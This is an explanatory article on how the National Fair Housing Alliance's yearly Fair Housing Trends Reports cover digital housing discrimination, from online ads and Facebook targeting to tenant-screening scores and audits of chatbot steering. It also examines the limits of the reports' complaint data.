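# Technology and digital discrimination in the National Fair Housing Alliance's Fair Housing Trends Reports

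## What are the Fair Housing Trends Reports, and when did they begin to cover technology?

The Fair Housing Trends Reports are a yearly series on housing discrimination in the United States, published by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a Washington, DC, civil rights organization founded in 1988. Each edition combines a national count of discrimination complaints with NFHA's account of recent lawsuits, its reading of federal policy and a list of the changes it wants. NFHA began the series in the mid-1990s (different editions give 1995 or 1996 as the year it started collecting complaints). The 2025 edition, which NFHA announced that November, covers complaints made in 2024.

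NFHA is an advocacy organization rather than a statistical agency. The 2018 edition, *Making Every Neighborhood a Place of Opportunity* (Abedin, Cloud and colleagues, 2018), describes it as a consortium of more than 220 private fair housing organizations, state and local civil rights agencies, and individuals. Many of these members take complaints from the public, investigate them and go to court. NFHA also sues, and it brought the best-known technology case in the reports. The reports therefore give a first-hand account of the litigation, but one written by a party to it.

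The law behind the series is the Fair Housing Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed on April 11, 1968, a week after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. It originally prohibited housing discrimination by race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, then disability and familial status (chiefly, having children in the household) in 1988. The Act covers rentals, sales, mortgage lending, homeowners insurance and advertising. NFHA's earliest arguments about technology relied on the advertising clause, which, as quoted in *Advertising and the Internet* (2015), says nobody may "make, print, or publish" a housing notice that indicates a preference based on a protected characteristic.

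### How NFHA compiles an edition

NFHA gets its complaint figures from four sources. Private, nonprofit fair housing organizations (FHOs) handle the most complaints, about three quarters of the total in 2018. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, supplies figures for the complaints it receives. State and local civil rights agencies supply theirs if they belong to HUD's Fair Housing Assistance Program (FHAP), which pays them to handle complaints. NFHA also counts lawsuits filed by the Department of Justice, which takes no complaints from the public. These lawsuits either allege a "pattern or practice" of discrimination or are cases that HUD referred because one side chose to have them heard in federal court. NFHA's 2019 edition, *Defending Against Unprecedented Attacks on Fair Housing*, uses figures from 80 member organizations, ten regional HUD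 offices and 83 FHAP agencies. The law firm Offit Kurman's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report*, a summary for housing providers, lists the same four sources for NFHA's 2025 edition.

NFHA sorts the complaints by the agency that received them, by region, by basis (the protected characteristic at issue) and by transaction type, such as rental, sale or lending. NFHA's *2024 Fair Housing Trends Report* follows that order, then presents case highlights under headings that include appraisal bias and disparate impact. NFHA selects these cases as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample. The report ends with recommendations to Congress, federal agencies and industry. According to NFHA's *Resource Center*, the web page where it lists its publications, the reports were once seven to ten pages long and grew to more than a hundred, and NFHA changed how it released the material in 2021.

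Each edition is named for its year of publication but reports complaints from the year before, so the 2019 edition contains the figures for 2018. FHOs report by calendar year, while HUD and the Justice Department report by federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. A complaint filed in November 2018 therefore counts toward the 2018 total if it went to an FHO, but not if it went to HUD.

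The text of each edition covers more recent events than its complaint data. The 2019 edition, for example, reports complaints from 2018 but also discusses a court settlement from March 2019 and a regulatory fight from that October. A new technology described in one chapter and a rise in complaints reported in another may therefore date from different years.

### Disparate impact and decisions nobody intended

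Much of what NFHA writes about automated systems depends on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects every applicant who has had an eviction case filed against them in the past seven years, including cases that a judge dismissed. The rule doesn't mention race, and the landlord doesn't intend to discriminate. But if 20 of every 100 Black applicants have such a filing, compared with 5 of every 100 White applicants, the rule rejects Black applicants at four times the rate. Under the doctrine, the landlord must then justify the rule, perhaps by showing that old filings predict unpaid rent. That justification looks weaker if a narrower rule that counted only the cases tenants lost would protect the landlord just as well.

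One real example, highlighted in the 2019 edition, is *De Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park*. A landlord demanded proof of legal residency from every adult occupant. The tenants produced statistics showing that the policy was ten times more likely to affect Latinos than other people. In September 2018, a federal appeals court held that the statistics were enough for an initial case of disparate impact and revived the tenants' claim.

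The disparate impact doctrine matters for software because it lets a claimant start from discriminatory results instead of having to prove intent. A scoring model has no intent, and its designers may never have thought about race, so a claimant would usually have no evidence that anyone meant to discriminate. As NFHA put it in 2019, credit scoring, pricing, marketing and automated underwriting can "operate in a hidden box", which makes it hard to trace a discriminatory result to anyone's purpose.

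The legal basis for disparate impact claims was less secure when NFHA first took up online discrimination. *A Step in the Right Direction*, the 2010 edition, noted that federal courts had accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act for four decades, but that the Supreme Court had never ruled on the point and HUD had no regulation covering the whole statute. HUD issued one in 2013, and the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the Act in 2015. By 2019 HUD was proposing to narrow its rule.

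### Online advertisements and the immunity of websites

The series covered technology by 2008 at the latest, though only as a minor topic. In the executive summary of *Dr. King's Dream Denied* (2008), NFHA estimated that more than 3.7 million acts of discrimination occurred each year and warned that the figure left out "discrimination via the internet". NFHA also listed the use of credit scores as a proxy for race among the concerns of 2007, long before it wrote about artificial intelligence.

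Classified ads drew sustained attention. Courts had long held newspapers liable for printing discriminatory housing ads, so newspapers screened them. The legal article *Lessons from Craigslist* (2010) credits that incentive with the near disappearance of such ads from public view. Websites faced no such pressure because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what other people post on them, and courts applied the shield to housing ads. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), an advocacy group, highlighted in its notice of the 2009 edition, *Report Finds Federal Fair Housing Enforcement Lagging*, that recent internet rulings were undermining laws written for print.

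NFHA and several of its members searched for the ads and found more than 7,500 during 2008. NFHA published a separate study, *For Rent: No Kids!*, in August 2009, and the 2010 edition covered the subject again. That edition quotes a Brooklyn landlord who wanted a "mature couple or single with no children" and an ad for a duplex in Evansville, Indiana, that promised a "Christian atmosphere".

Because the site could not be held liable, enforcement targeted the people who posted the ads. An administrative law judge in Indiana ruled that an ad calling a home perfect for "professionals, professional students, couples" indicated an illegal preference against families with children. The Massachusetts attorney general's office sent 25 demand letters to owners and brokers over ads on the classifieds site craigslist and collected $18,250. NFHA compared this work to chasing drips instead of turning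 off the faucet. It argued that if websites were liable, they would build the filters themselves, as newspapers in effect had.

The argument is sound as an account of incentives, but it is less clear who posted most of the ads. Rigel Oliveri, a law professor at the University of Missouri, reviewed 10,000 online housing ads from ten large US cities. According to *Online housing discrimination primarily done by roommate-seekers, familial status, study finds* (2011), a news summary of her work, people looking for roommates had posted almost all of the discriminatory ads, most of which concerned familial status. NFHA's printed examples all offer two- or three-bedroom homes and read like landlords' ads. Both accounts can be true, since NFHA was looking for violations by housing providers and Oliveri was reviewing a broad set of listings. But a reader of only the 2010 edition would probably assume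 that landlords wrote nearly all the illegal posts, which Oliveri's findings do not support.

### From the wording of an ad to its audience: the Facebook case

The discriminatory wording in craigslist ads was visible to anyone who read them. By the 2018 edition, NFHA's concern had shifted to ads that had no discriminatory wording but that some people would never see.

Abedin and colleagues traced the story to October 2016, when the news organization ProPublica reported that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users it had assigned to Black, Hispanic and other "ethnic affinities". Facebook promised in February 2017 to end the practice for housing, employment and credit ads. That November, ProPublica bought dozens of rental ads and asked Facebook not to show them to groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps, and Facebook approved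 all of the ads.

NFHA and three local partners then ran their own test. They invented a real estate firm, prepared dozens of housing ads and recorded the choices that Facebook's advertising system offered them. The exclusions worked in two ways:

- Direct exclusion. Ready-made lists let an advertiser shut out women, men, families with children, or mothers with children of particular ages.
- Exclusion by proxy. An advertiser could shut out people by interest, where the interest stood in for a protected trait. Disabled veterans and accessible parking permits pointed to disability; English as a second language pointed to national origin.

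The four organizations sued Facebook in federal court in New York in March 2018. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a site from liability for other people's content, but the plaintiffs objected to menus that Facebook had written. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting their view that the Act did not block the suit.

Facebook settled in March 2019, and the 2019 edition describes the terms. The company agreed to create a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads, where advertisers could not target by protected characteristics or their proxies. It also agreed to build a page where anyone could see all current housing ads, warn advertisers against unlawful discrimination, and work with NFHA on fair housing training for its staff. NFHA won the right to test whether the changes worked. Facebook also paid the plaintiffs damages and fees and gave them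 advertising credit on its platform.

In two separate investigations, a newsroom and NFHA's group submitted ads and recorded what happened. Their results are about the best possible evidence of what the system allowed, but they don't show how often real landlords used the exclusions or how many people missed a home because of them. The settlement bound Facebook, but it was not a ruling and did not change the immunity of other websites.

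NFHA's 2019 account of Facebook is a little simpler and less exact than the one in the 2018 edition. In 2019 NFHA wrote that Facebook's platform had let housing providers exclude Black, Latino and Asian American users but had no category for excluding White users. The 2018 edition cites ProPublica's reporting for the racial exclusions, says that Facebook had already removed some of those options, and describes a lawsuit about the options that remained, chiefly sex and family status.

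### Algorithmic bias in the 2018 and 2019 editions

Alongside the Facebook story, the 2018 edition has a short section titled "Big Data and Fair Housing". Abedin and colleagues wrote that a predictive tool can come to discriminate in three ways: its data may reflect past segregation, the assumptions used in processing may be prejudiced, and users may introduce their own biases. They gave few examples and treated the matter as one for the next fifty years. They also pointed to an obstacle to detecting such discrimination. Researchers and journalists had sued the Justice Department in 2016, arguing that a federal computer crime law kept them from testing websites for it, and in March 2018 a judge let part of the case go forward.

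The edition is more specific about credit scores. A score can correlate with race without using it as an input, because variables such as the type of credit a person holds can act as proxies for race. The edition cites Consumer Financial Protection Bureau figures showing that almost 30 percent of Black and Latino adults had no credit record or too little credit history to be scored, compared with about 17 percent of White adults.

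A year later, NFHA no longer wrote about technology as something in the future. Its chapter "Fair Housing in the Digital Age" listed the systems already used in the market: automated underwriting, credit and insurance scoring, risk-based loan pricing, tenant selection tools, and rent-setting programs modeled on airline fares. It also described a mechanism, roughly as follows.

1. Segregation left communities of color with few banks and many payday lenders, check cashers and other fringe creditors.
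2. Those creditors do not report on-time payments to the credit bureaus, but a debt that goes to collection does show up.
3. Their customers therefore build up either no record or a bad one, however reliably most of them pay.
4. A model that learns from such records marks these customers as risky or cannot score them at all, and mainstream lenders turn them away.
5. They go back to the fringe lenders, and the next round of data looks the same.

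This is a plausible account of how a system can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and it explains why NFHA cared so much about disparate impact. The chapter cites research for parts of the account, such as the distribution of bank branches and the share of people without scores, but does not test the whole account on any particular lender's model.

Citing economists at Berkeley, NFHA reported in the 2019 chapter that lenders who price loans by algorithm discriminate against borrowers of color, and that these borrowers overpay by $765 million a year on purchase and refinance loans. The suggested reason is that pricing systems charge more to people who seem unlikely to shop around, and residents of areas with few banks have fewer places to shop. In its *2022 Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022), NFHA wrote that Black and Latino borrowers lose the same $765 million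 "due to discriminatory statistical or Machine Learning (ML) mortgage pricing algorithms". The 2019 chapter had given that figure as an estimate of total overcharging, without attributing all of it to algorithms.

The 2019 edition covered tenant screening by describing a lawsuit the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had brought against CoreLogic. The company's CrimSAFE product interprets an applicant's criminal record and reports to the landlord whether the person qualifies. The center alleged that CrimSAFE disqualified people over arrests that never led to a conviction, and that this discriminated by race, national origin and disability. CoreLogic argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to screening companies. In March 2019 a federal judge rejected that argument and allowed the claims to proceed. The ruling was significant for the industry because it meant a software vendor could be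 held liable along with the landlord. It came early in the case, and the judge had not yet decided whether CrimSAFE discriminated.

NFHA saw technology as a potential benefit as well as a threat. In the same chapter, it argues that modelers can use AI to detect discriminatory signals and adjust for them, and that data on rent payments and cash flow could give a fairer picture of people without credit scores.

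### The Tech Equity Initiative

NFHA's enforcement, policy and legal specialists wrote the 2019 edition. Over the next few years, the organization hired technical staff for a program called the Tech Equity Initiative, headed by Michael Akinwumi, a data scientist and NFHA's Chief Tech Equity Officer. The staff list in NFHA's *Fair Housing Trends Report* (2023) includes an associate software engineer.

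The Initiative released much of its work separately from the Trends Reports. In 2021 it wrote a policy agenda for financial regulators with FairPlay AI, a company that works on fairness in lending models, and the Brookings Institution published it. The Initiative also developed Purpose, Process, and Monitoring, a framework for auditing credit scoring, automated underwriting, digital advertising and tenant screening. By the end of 2022 it had used the framework to audit an automated valuation model, a program that estimates a home's value.

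The team reviewed nine open-source toolkits for measuring or reducing bias, studied three of them closely (IBM's, Microsoft's and scikit-fairness), and tested some of the techniques on federal mortgage data. NFHA reported that a basic model with no correction reproduced the unfair denial rates already in the data. It also found that each toolkit could pursue only one objective at a time, so none could improve fairness for several groups at once, or reduce bias against one group while raising the model's accuracy. This is a practical problem for lenders, who have to consider every protected group as well as losses on bad loans.

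The Initiative later grew into NFHA's Responsible AI Lab, its current unit for technology research and policy. The interest in auditing carried over into the series. In its press statement (2025) on the 2025 edition, NFHA called for mandatory fairness audits of AI systems.

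## What do the complaint figures show about digital discrimination?

The complaint figures show very little about digital discrimination because NFHA does not count it separately. The tables in the 2024 and 2025 editions group complaints by basis, transaction type and receiving agency, but have no category for online platforms, algorithms or AI. If a landlord turns down a Black applicant because of a screening company's score and she complains of race discrimination, NFHA counts her case as a rental complaint based on race, just as it would if the landlord had turned her away in person.

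The 2024 edition describes a complaint to HUD by HOPE Fair Housing Center, an FHO, about Oak Park Apartments, a large Illinois landlord that refused anyone with any eviction history. HOPE argued that the policy disproportionately excluded Black renters. A landlord can apply such a rule by hand or through screening software, and the tables would show one rental complaint in either case, however many applicants the rule had excluded.

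These are the closest categories the tables offer:

| Transaction type | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 191 | 108 | −43% |
| Mortgage lending | 294 | 220 | −25% |
| Appraisal | 87 | 39 | −55% |
| Rental | 28,483 | 27,007 | −5% |
| All complaints | 34,150 | 32,321 | −5% |

Advertising, lending and appraisal together made up about 1 percent of complaints in 2024. Rentals made up 84 percent, or 27,007 complaints, and any complaints about tenant screening are mixed in with the other rental complaints.

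Advertising seems the best match for the craigslist and Facebook disputes, but the tables do not separate online ads from print. FHOs supplied every advertising complaint in both years. The zeros for HUD and the FHAP agencies probably do not mean that nobody complained to them about an ad, because a zero in these tables can mean that an agency does not sort its cases that way. HUD and the FHAP agencies each put nearly a third of their 2024 complaints under "other". The Justice Department's row has a zero for harassment in 2024, although NFHA writes in the same edition that 11 of the department's 44 cases involved sexual harassment.

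Of the complaints FHOs reported to NFHA about characteristics that only state or local law protects, 310 concerned criminal background in 2024, down from 336 in 2023. Some of these probably began with a screening report, since tenant screening usually includes a criminal records check. But a landlord can also ask about convictions on the application form, and NFHA doesn't say how many complaints were of each kind.

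### The apparent fall in appraisal complaints

The appraisal row is the clearest case of a misleading total. NFHA first counted appraisal complaints separately for 2023, when FHOs reported 24, HUD 31 and FHAP agencies 32, for a total of 87. For 2024, HUD and the FHAP agencies gave NFHA no information on appraisals, so the total of 39 comes entirely from FHOs. FHOs, the only source with figures for both years, recorded an increase from 24 to 39, even though four fewer of them reported. NFHA explains this in the text, but the table has zeros in place of the missing figures, so anyone who looked only at the table would conclude that appraisal complaints had fallen by more than half.

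The increase is also weak evidence, because it amounts to 15 complaints and some groups may still have been getting used to the new category in 2023. The figures also do not show whether a person or an automated valuation model produced the disputed value.

People can also report the same conduct under different categories. Harassment complaints fell from 1,521 to 815 in 2024 while retaliation complaints rose from 234 to 472, and NFHA suggests that some people may have reported harassment as retaliation. Similarly, someone who blamed an online platform for losing an apartment could reasonably file the complaint under "rental", "advertising" or "other".

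The 2024 edition has some small mismatches between its text and its tables as well. The text gives 28,483 rental complaints and 1,521 harassment complaints, while the transaction table gives 28,343 and 1,502. Those two gaps, of 140 and 19, account for the whole difference between the headline total of 34,150 and the table's 33,991. The text also gives 17,986 disability complaints where the table has 17,968, which looks like two swapped digits. An error of 159 is trivial in a total of 34,000, but it is almost as large as the entire advertising category, so small changes in the small categories deserve little weight. (The table above uses the figures in the text, which NFHA repeated a year later.)

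### The missing federal data in the 2026 edition

The latest figures have a much larger gap. For the first time since the series began, HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their data, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). HUD also refused to share data from the FHAP agencies. NFHA compiled the Justice Department's cases from the department's public website but had no substitute for the HUD and FHAP data.

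The 2026 edition's total of 20,805 complaints for 2025 covers only FHOs and the Justice Department. The same sources had 24,001 in 2024 (23,957 complaints to FHOs and 44 Justice Department cases), so complaints fell by 13 percent. The published 2024 total of 32,321 also includes 8,320 complaints handled by HUD and the FHAP agencies. Comparing 20,805 with that total would give a fall of 36 percent, mostly because the 2025 figure excludes HUD and the FHAP agencies.

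The same caution applies to the shares. *No Data, No Funding, No Enforcement* (2026), an article by the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, makes the better comparison by using only FHO and Justice Department complaints. On that basis, disability's share rose from 51 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2025, although the number of disability complaints fell. NFHA's figures, 54.6 percent in 2024 and just over 55 percent in 2025, make the share look almost unchanged.

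NFHA has long worried about automated underwriting and pricing in lending. HUD and the FHAP agencies supplied 72 of the 220 lending complaints in 2024, so the right baseline for a 2025 lending figure is the remaining 148. For rentals, the baseline without HUD and FHAP complaints is 21,877 instead of 27,007.

The government's reason for withholding the complaint count from NFHA is unclear. Two HUD statements defend the department's wider approach to enforcement but don't explain this decision. A HUD spokesperson told Bankrate, a personal finance site, that the department would no longer divert its "finite resources" to "meritless cases". In HUD's announcement that it had cut its case backlog by 27 percent, Assistant Secretary Craig Trainor said that investigators under President Biden had "chased nonexistent discrimination emanating from statistical disparities". Trainor's statement is relevant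 to digital discrimination because a claim against an algorithm usually has to start from a statistical disparity.

### Funding cuts as a cause of lower counts

NFHA attributes much of the recent decline in complaints to fair housing organizations' reduced capacity. A complaint is counted only if an organization is open to receive it and has the staff to report it. In 2025, fewer organizations were open and fewer had the staff to report complaints.

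The cuts affected even the 2024 figures. NFHA began collecting that year's data from FHOs in April 2025, two months after a number of them had their funding disrupted. Some had closed or laid off staff, and several could not submit any data. The number of FHOs reporting fell from 86 to 82, and their complaint total fell by 1,832. FHOs averaged about 300 complaints each in 2023, so the loss of four average-sized groups would account for roughly 1,200 of that drop, but the missing groups may have been small.

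The 13 percent fall a year later had a different cause. DREDF reports that 62 groups, or 76 percent of the NFHA members that submitted data, had their funding disrupted in 2025. That implies about 82 groups submitted data, as many as the year before, so the fall came mostly from groups reporting fewer complaints. Of the 62 groups, 58 reduced services, 14 cut staff, and 11 scaled back or stopped taking new cases.

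The timing fits NFHA's explanation. According to a letter to HUD's secretary released by the Office of Rep. Al Green (2026), HUD tried to terminate the groups' grants in 2025, a federal judge blocked it, HUD then refused to distribute other grant money, and in July a judge rejected its argument for doing so. The White House budget office did not release that fiscal year's funds until November 20. But nobody knows how many people would have complained if the money had arrived on time, so we can't tell how much of the decline the cuts caused.

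The cuts led fifteen groups to reduce or stop testing, which is especially important for detecting hidden discrimination. In a test, people pose as applicants so that investigators can compare how a housing provider treats them. In a Mississippi case it settled in fiscal 2023, the Justice Department alleged that the managers of three apartment complexes had steered Black testers to one complex and falsely told them that the other two were full. An ordinary applicant would have had no reason to doubt that. NFHA's investigation of Facebook also relied on a test. The Justice Department filed only three "pattern or practice" cases in fiscal 2025, down from 21 the year before, according to DREDF.

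Changes at HUD may reduce the counts further:

- An English-only form. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Leads 79-Organization Coalition Opposing HUD's English-Only Discrimination Complaint Form*, puts the share of the public that HUD's redesigned form would shut out at nine percent.
- Fewer staff. HUD's fair housing office has about a third of the employees it had in January 2025, according to DREDF, and has been referring cases to local groups. A referral can move a complaint from HUD's column to the FHOs' without any change in what happened to the tenant.

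The local groups' funding was still uncertain in 2026. In August, a judge blocked new HUD grant rules. The rules would have defunded more than 100 of the groups, according to the NFHA press release *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026).

NFHA's explanation for the decline is reasonable, but NFHA interprets increases and decreases differently. In the 2024 edition, when complaints were at a record, it wrote of a "troubling increase". When the total fell the next year, NFHA's *New Fair Housing Trends Report Finds Pervasive Discrimination* (2025) described it as one of the highest in more than two decades. National Mortgage News' *Fair housing complaints stay near historic peak in 2024* ranked it third since 2014. A section of the 2026 edition is headed "Lower Numbers Don't Mean Fewer Acts of Illegal Discrimination". That is true, but higher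 numbers don't necessarily mean more discrimination either, since better funding and more outreach would also raise the count.

### Why an algorithm may produce few complaints

NFHA writes in both the 2024 and 2025 editions that the complaints represent a small portion of millions of incidents a year, and it has never treated its totals as a measure of how much discrimination occurs. Many incidents go unreported because discrimination is often hard to identify or document, many victims expect nothing will be done, and some fear that a landlord will retaliate.

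Software probably makes the first of these problems worse. A rejected renter rarely sees the score behind the decision or knows much about the company that produced it. She also cannot see whether the landlord accepted other people with records like hers, so she cannot tell a biased score from an accurate one.

Victims of biased appraisals can sometimes test for bias by getting a second appraisal. In *Bailey v. Santander Bank*, a mixed-race couple in Connecticut said that the bank's appraiser had valued their home at $780,000, too low for the refinancing they wanted. They took down their family photos and artwork and had the husband, who is White, greet a second appraiser, who valued the house at $1.2 million. They could then show a court both valuations, and the bank settled. A renter can't easily test a screening score this way, because her credit and court records will be the same the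 second time.

The mix of complaints fits the idea that people report the discrimination they can see. Disability accounts for more than half of complaints, and many disability cases involve a request that the landlord refused, such as one for a ramp or an assistance animal, so the tenant knows about the refusal. By contrast, NFHA says discrimination in homeowners insurance is difficult to identify "because it is rarely overt". It recorded only 27 insurance complaints in 2024 and 15 in 2023.

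But those 27 complaints are also what one would expect if insurers seldom discriminated. The same is true of tenant screening and lending models. A low count is consistent with both widespread hidden harm and very little harm, so it cannot show which is true. If NFHA took the scarcity of complaints as evidence that algorithms hide discrimination well, even zero complaints could not be evidence against that claim.

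A complaint does not prove discrimination. HUD and the FHAP agencies closed 8,188 cases in fiscal 2024. They found no reasonable cause in 53 percent of them and issued a charge or a finding of cause in 6 percent. Another 28 percent were settled, or were withdrawn after the parties resolved the matter. In some of the "no cause" cases, discrimination may have occurred but the agencies lacked the evidence to show it. This is a particular risk when the evidence is inside a vendor's model.

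Better evidence would have to come from actively searching for discrimination. When NFHA and its members searched for illegal online housing ads in 2008, they found more than 7,500, while there were 191 advertising complaints nationwide in 2023. The years and methods are too different for the ratio to mean much, but it seems clear that few people who see an illegal ad report it. HUD can also open a complaint without waiting for a victim to come forward. This power is well suited to investigating automated systems, because HUD could examine a company's decisions across many applicants. HUD used it twice in fiscal 2023 and once, in a lending case, in fiscal 2024.

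NFHA could also add a technology category, as it did for appraisals. This would separate complaints about online ads and known screening products from other rental cases, but it would miss applicants who never learned that software was involved.

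## What do the AI chapters since 2024 say, and how well are they supported?

NFHA's AI chapters describe many ways technology could cause housing discrimination, but they give little evidence that it has. Most of their figures measure how widely people use AI tools, and several don't match their sources. The chapters have grown from one page in 2024 to three in 2025 and six in 2026.

### The 2024 chapter

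"The Emergence of Algorithmic Bias" is mostly about NFHA. NFHA writes that it has worked on automated systems since its founding, beginning with credit scores, insurance scores and lending models. Its lawsuit against Facebook convinced it that technology was "the new civil and human rights frontier" and that a civil rights group had to lead on it. The chapter lists NFHA's technology work since then, including contributions to the White House's AI Bill of Rights and to federal guidance on managing AI risk.

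The only new evidence comes from the survey NFHA uses to collect complaint data. In the survey for 2023, NFHA asked about algorithmic bias for the first time. It asked how well informed each organization was and whether it had any cases in which an automated system might have treated someone unfairly. It also asked how many cases involved lenders that had explained a refusal badly, and whether an automated system might have played a part in those cases.

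NFHA published only the answers about awareness, which ranged from "very aware to very little awareness". It did not publish the number of cases, which would have been the closest thing in the series to a count of digital discrimination. That count would have been hard to interpret, since a group that knows little about automated systems will probably miss some cases. NFHA concluded that it needed to train its own members first.

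The same edition's case highlights include a more concrete dispute. Rosemarie Vargas, a Hispanic mother with a disability, said that her Facebook searches for housing in Manhattan turned up no ads, while a White friend who used the same criteria got better results. In October 2023 a federal appeals court revived her lawsuit, ruling only that she could sue, not that Facebook had discriminated.

### AI tools for home buyers

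The 2025 chapter covers six technologies. NFHA cites no court ruling or controlled test that found discrimination by any of them, so the chapter mostly lists predicted risks.

The main risk for home buyers is steering, which means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of a protected characteristic. A real estate agent can steer by choosing which homes to show. A chatbot could do it by suggesting different areas to a Black user and a White user with the same budget and preferences, and neither user would see the other's suggestions.

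NFHA introduces the subject with a survey by the listings site Realtor.com. NFHA reports that 82 percent of Americans use AI tools for information about the housing market and concludes that AI is "now nearly as influential as experienced real estate professionals". The survey doesn't support either statement as worded. According to Realtor.com's press release, *82% of Americans Use AI for Housing Market Information* (2025), the company surveyed 1,000 adults over two days in August 2025, all of whom wanted to buy or sell a home or had done so in the past two years. The 82 percent therefore describes recent and prospective buyers and sellers, although Realtor.com's own headline also applies it to Americans in general.

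The claim about influence depends on a question about which sources make people "smarter" about the market, where agents got 62 percent and AI 61 percent. But people can learn from a source without following its advice, and respondents rated agents most accurate. Realtor.com also had a commercial interest, because it launched an AI search tool on the day it released the survey.

Other surveys suggest lower use. NerdWallet, a personal finance site, found in its 2025 home buyer report that 48 percent of people planning to buy within a year expected to use AI tools. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America Institute finding that about a third of Gen Z had used AI for homebuying research in the previous 12 months. The groups and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 82 percent figure looks like the high end.

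None of these surveys tests for steering. Researchers audited GPT-4 for it in 2024, in work cited by *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a later study of AI housing recommendations. NFHA's 2025 chapter doesn't cite that audit. In a larger audit by NFHA's own lab, reported in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam, Mügge-Durum and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to recommend zip codes to buyers whose race was stated in the prompt. They adapted the paired tests that fair housing investigators run on landlords, using prompts in place of human testers.

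In his newsletter post *Code, Community, and Environment*, Michael Akinwumi, who heads the lab, described a similar demonstration at NFHA's 2026 conference. A model given a White buyer's profile recommended only affluent, mostly White parts of New Orleans and left out comparable historically Black neighborhoods. The models also used words such as "diversity" only for Black buyers. He wrote that the lab's study had found the same kind of pattern.

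This is much better evidence of steering than a survey of AI use, because it compares what the models recommend to different buyers. It still doesn't show how often steering happens in practice. Many users never tell a chatbot their race, and nobody has shown that a buyer chose a different home because of a chatbot's recommendations.

### The tenant screening surveys

Screening companies once mainly gave landlords an applicant's credit, eviction and criminal records. Many now add a risk score or a recommendation to accept or decline, and some predict whether the applicant will pay late or damage the property. These predictions could be discriminatory without the landlord or the applicant knowing. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a study by the California advocacy group TechEquity, gives the hypothetical example of a single mother who gets a high damage score because she has a young son.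 That could be discrimination based on familial status.

NFHA relies on TechEquity for its figures. TechEquity and Wonyoung So, a doctoral candidate at MIT, surveyed 1,106 renters and 407 landlords in California in January and February 2024. A market research firm recruited and paid both groups. The renters and landlords were separate samples, so the study can't match a renter's application with the screening report a landlord received.

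NFHA correctly reports TechEquity's original finding that almost two-thirds of the landlords received an AI-generated score or recommendation. But the landlord questionnaire never mentions AI. It asks whether the screening service provides background reports, a recommendation or a risk score, and TechEquity counted every recommendation and score as AI. A simple rule such as "decline anyone with a credit score under 600" would therefore count too. About half of the landlords used Zillow, which by TechEquity's own account passes on background reports without adding a score or recommendation. (They could name more than one service.)

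TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) then gave the California figure as 57.5 percent, without explaining the change. It added surveys of 100 landlords and 600 renters in each of Georgia and North Carolina, and warned that these samples were modest. NFHA writes that roughly 60 percent of landlords in those two states received AI-enabled reports, but 60 percent was the average for all three states. The figures were 65 percent in Georgia and 63 percent in North Carolina. The error makes little difference, but it suggests NFHA did not check the numbers closely.

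NFHA's most serious claim is that Black and Latino applicants were "almost half as likely" as White applicants to be accepted. The finding comes from the California renters. TechEquity wrote that Black and Latino respondents were "nearly half as likely" to be accepted, and gave "46% and 43% respectively" in parentheses. It said the gap persisted after controlling for factors such as income.

The percentages could compare either probabilities or odds. The 2025 update says White respondents were more than twice as likely to be accepted, which suggests that Black renters were 46 percent as likely as White renters to be accepted and Latino renters 43 percent as likely. But TechEquity used a regression to predict acceptance, and regressions of this type often produce ratios of odds. If 90 of every 100 White applicants were accepted, their odds would be 9 to 1. Odds 46 percent as high would be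 about 4.1 to 1, or about 81 acceptances per 100 applicants. That would be a real gap, but a much smaller one than the update's wording suggests.

Whichever reading is right, the finding isn't about AI, because TechEquity asked renters about their applications in general and only 3 percent could name the company that had screened them. TechEquity states that its research "doesn't establish a causal link between automated tenant screening and racial disparities". NFHA omits that warning and says algorithmic screening is "clearly" embedding exclusionary risk in the rental market. The survey is good evidence that renters don't know who is screening them, but it can't show whether or how the software affected the racial gap.

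The evidence on how landlords use the reports is stronger. *Which Information Matters* (So, 2023) presents an experiment in which landlords assessed simulated screening reports and applied blanket policies. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, a law journal article, describes research in which landlords relied mainly on the score even when the records contained important context, such as the dismissal of an eviction case. In TechEquity's California survey, 37 percent of landlords said they followed the score or recommendation, while 60 percent said they reviewed it individually. Many landlords therefore probably won't correct a biased score.

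### Are screening companies covered by the Fair Housing Act?

Screening companies argue that they only supply information and that the landlord makes the decision. CoreLogic made this argument in the Connecticut case over its criminal records product. It lost at an early stage in 2019, but after a trial in 2023 the court ruled for the company on the Fair Housing Act claims, because the landlord had decided to reject the applicant. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center appealed.

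A federal judge in Massachusetts took a different view that same month, in a case against SafeRent Solutions. The company had scored two Black renters, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, below their prospective landlords' minimums. *A Home for Digital Equity*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that Douglas had 26 years of good rental history with one landlord. She blamed her low score on a single eviction and debts unrelated to rent.

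According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*, Louis had a housing voucher, a cosigner with a high credit score and a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent's system ignored vouchers, which pay part of the rent and so reduce the landlord's risk. They argued that this had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters, who are more likely to have vouchers. SafeRent replied that it did not make housing decisions. The judge let the Fair Housing Act claim proceed, and SafeRent later settled for $2.275 million without admitting it had broken the law.

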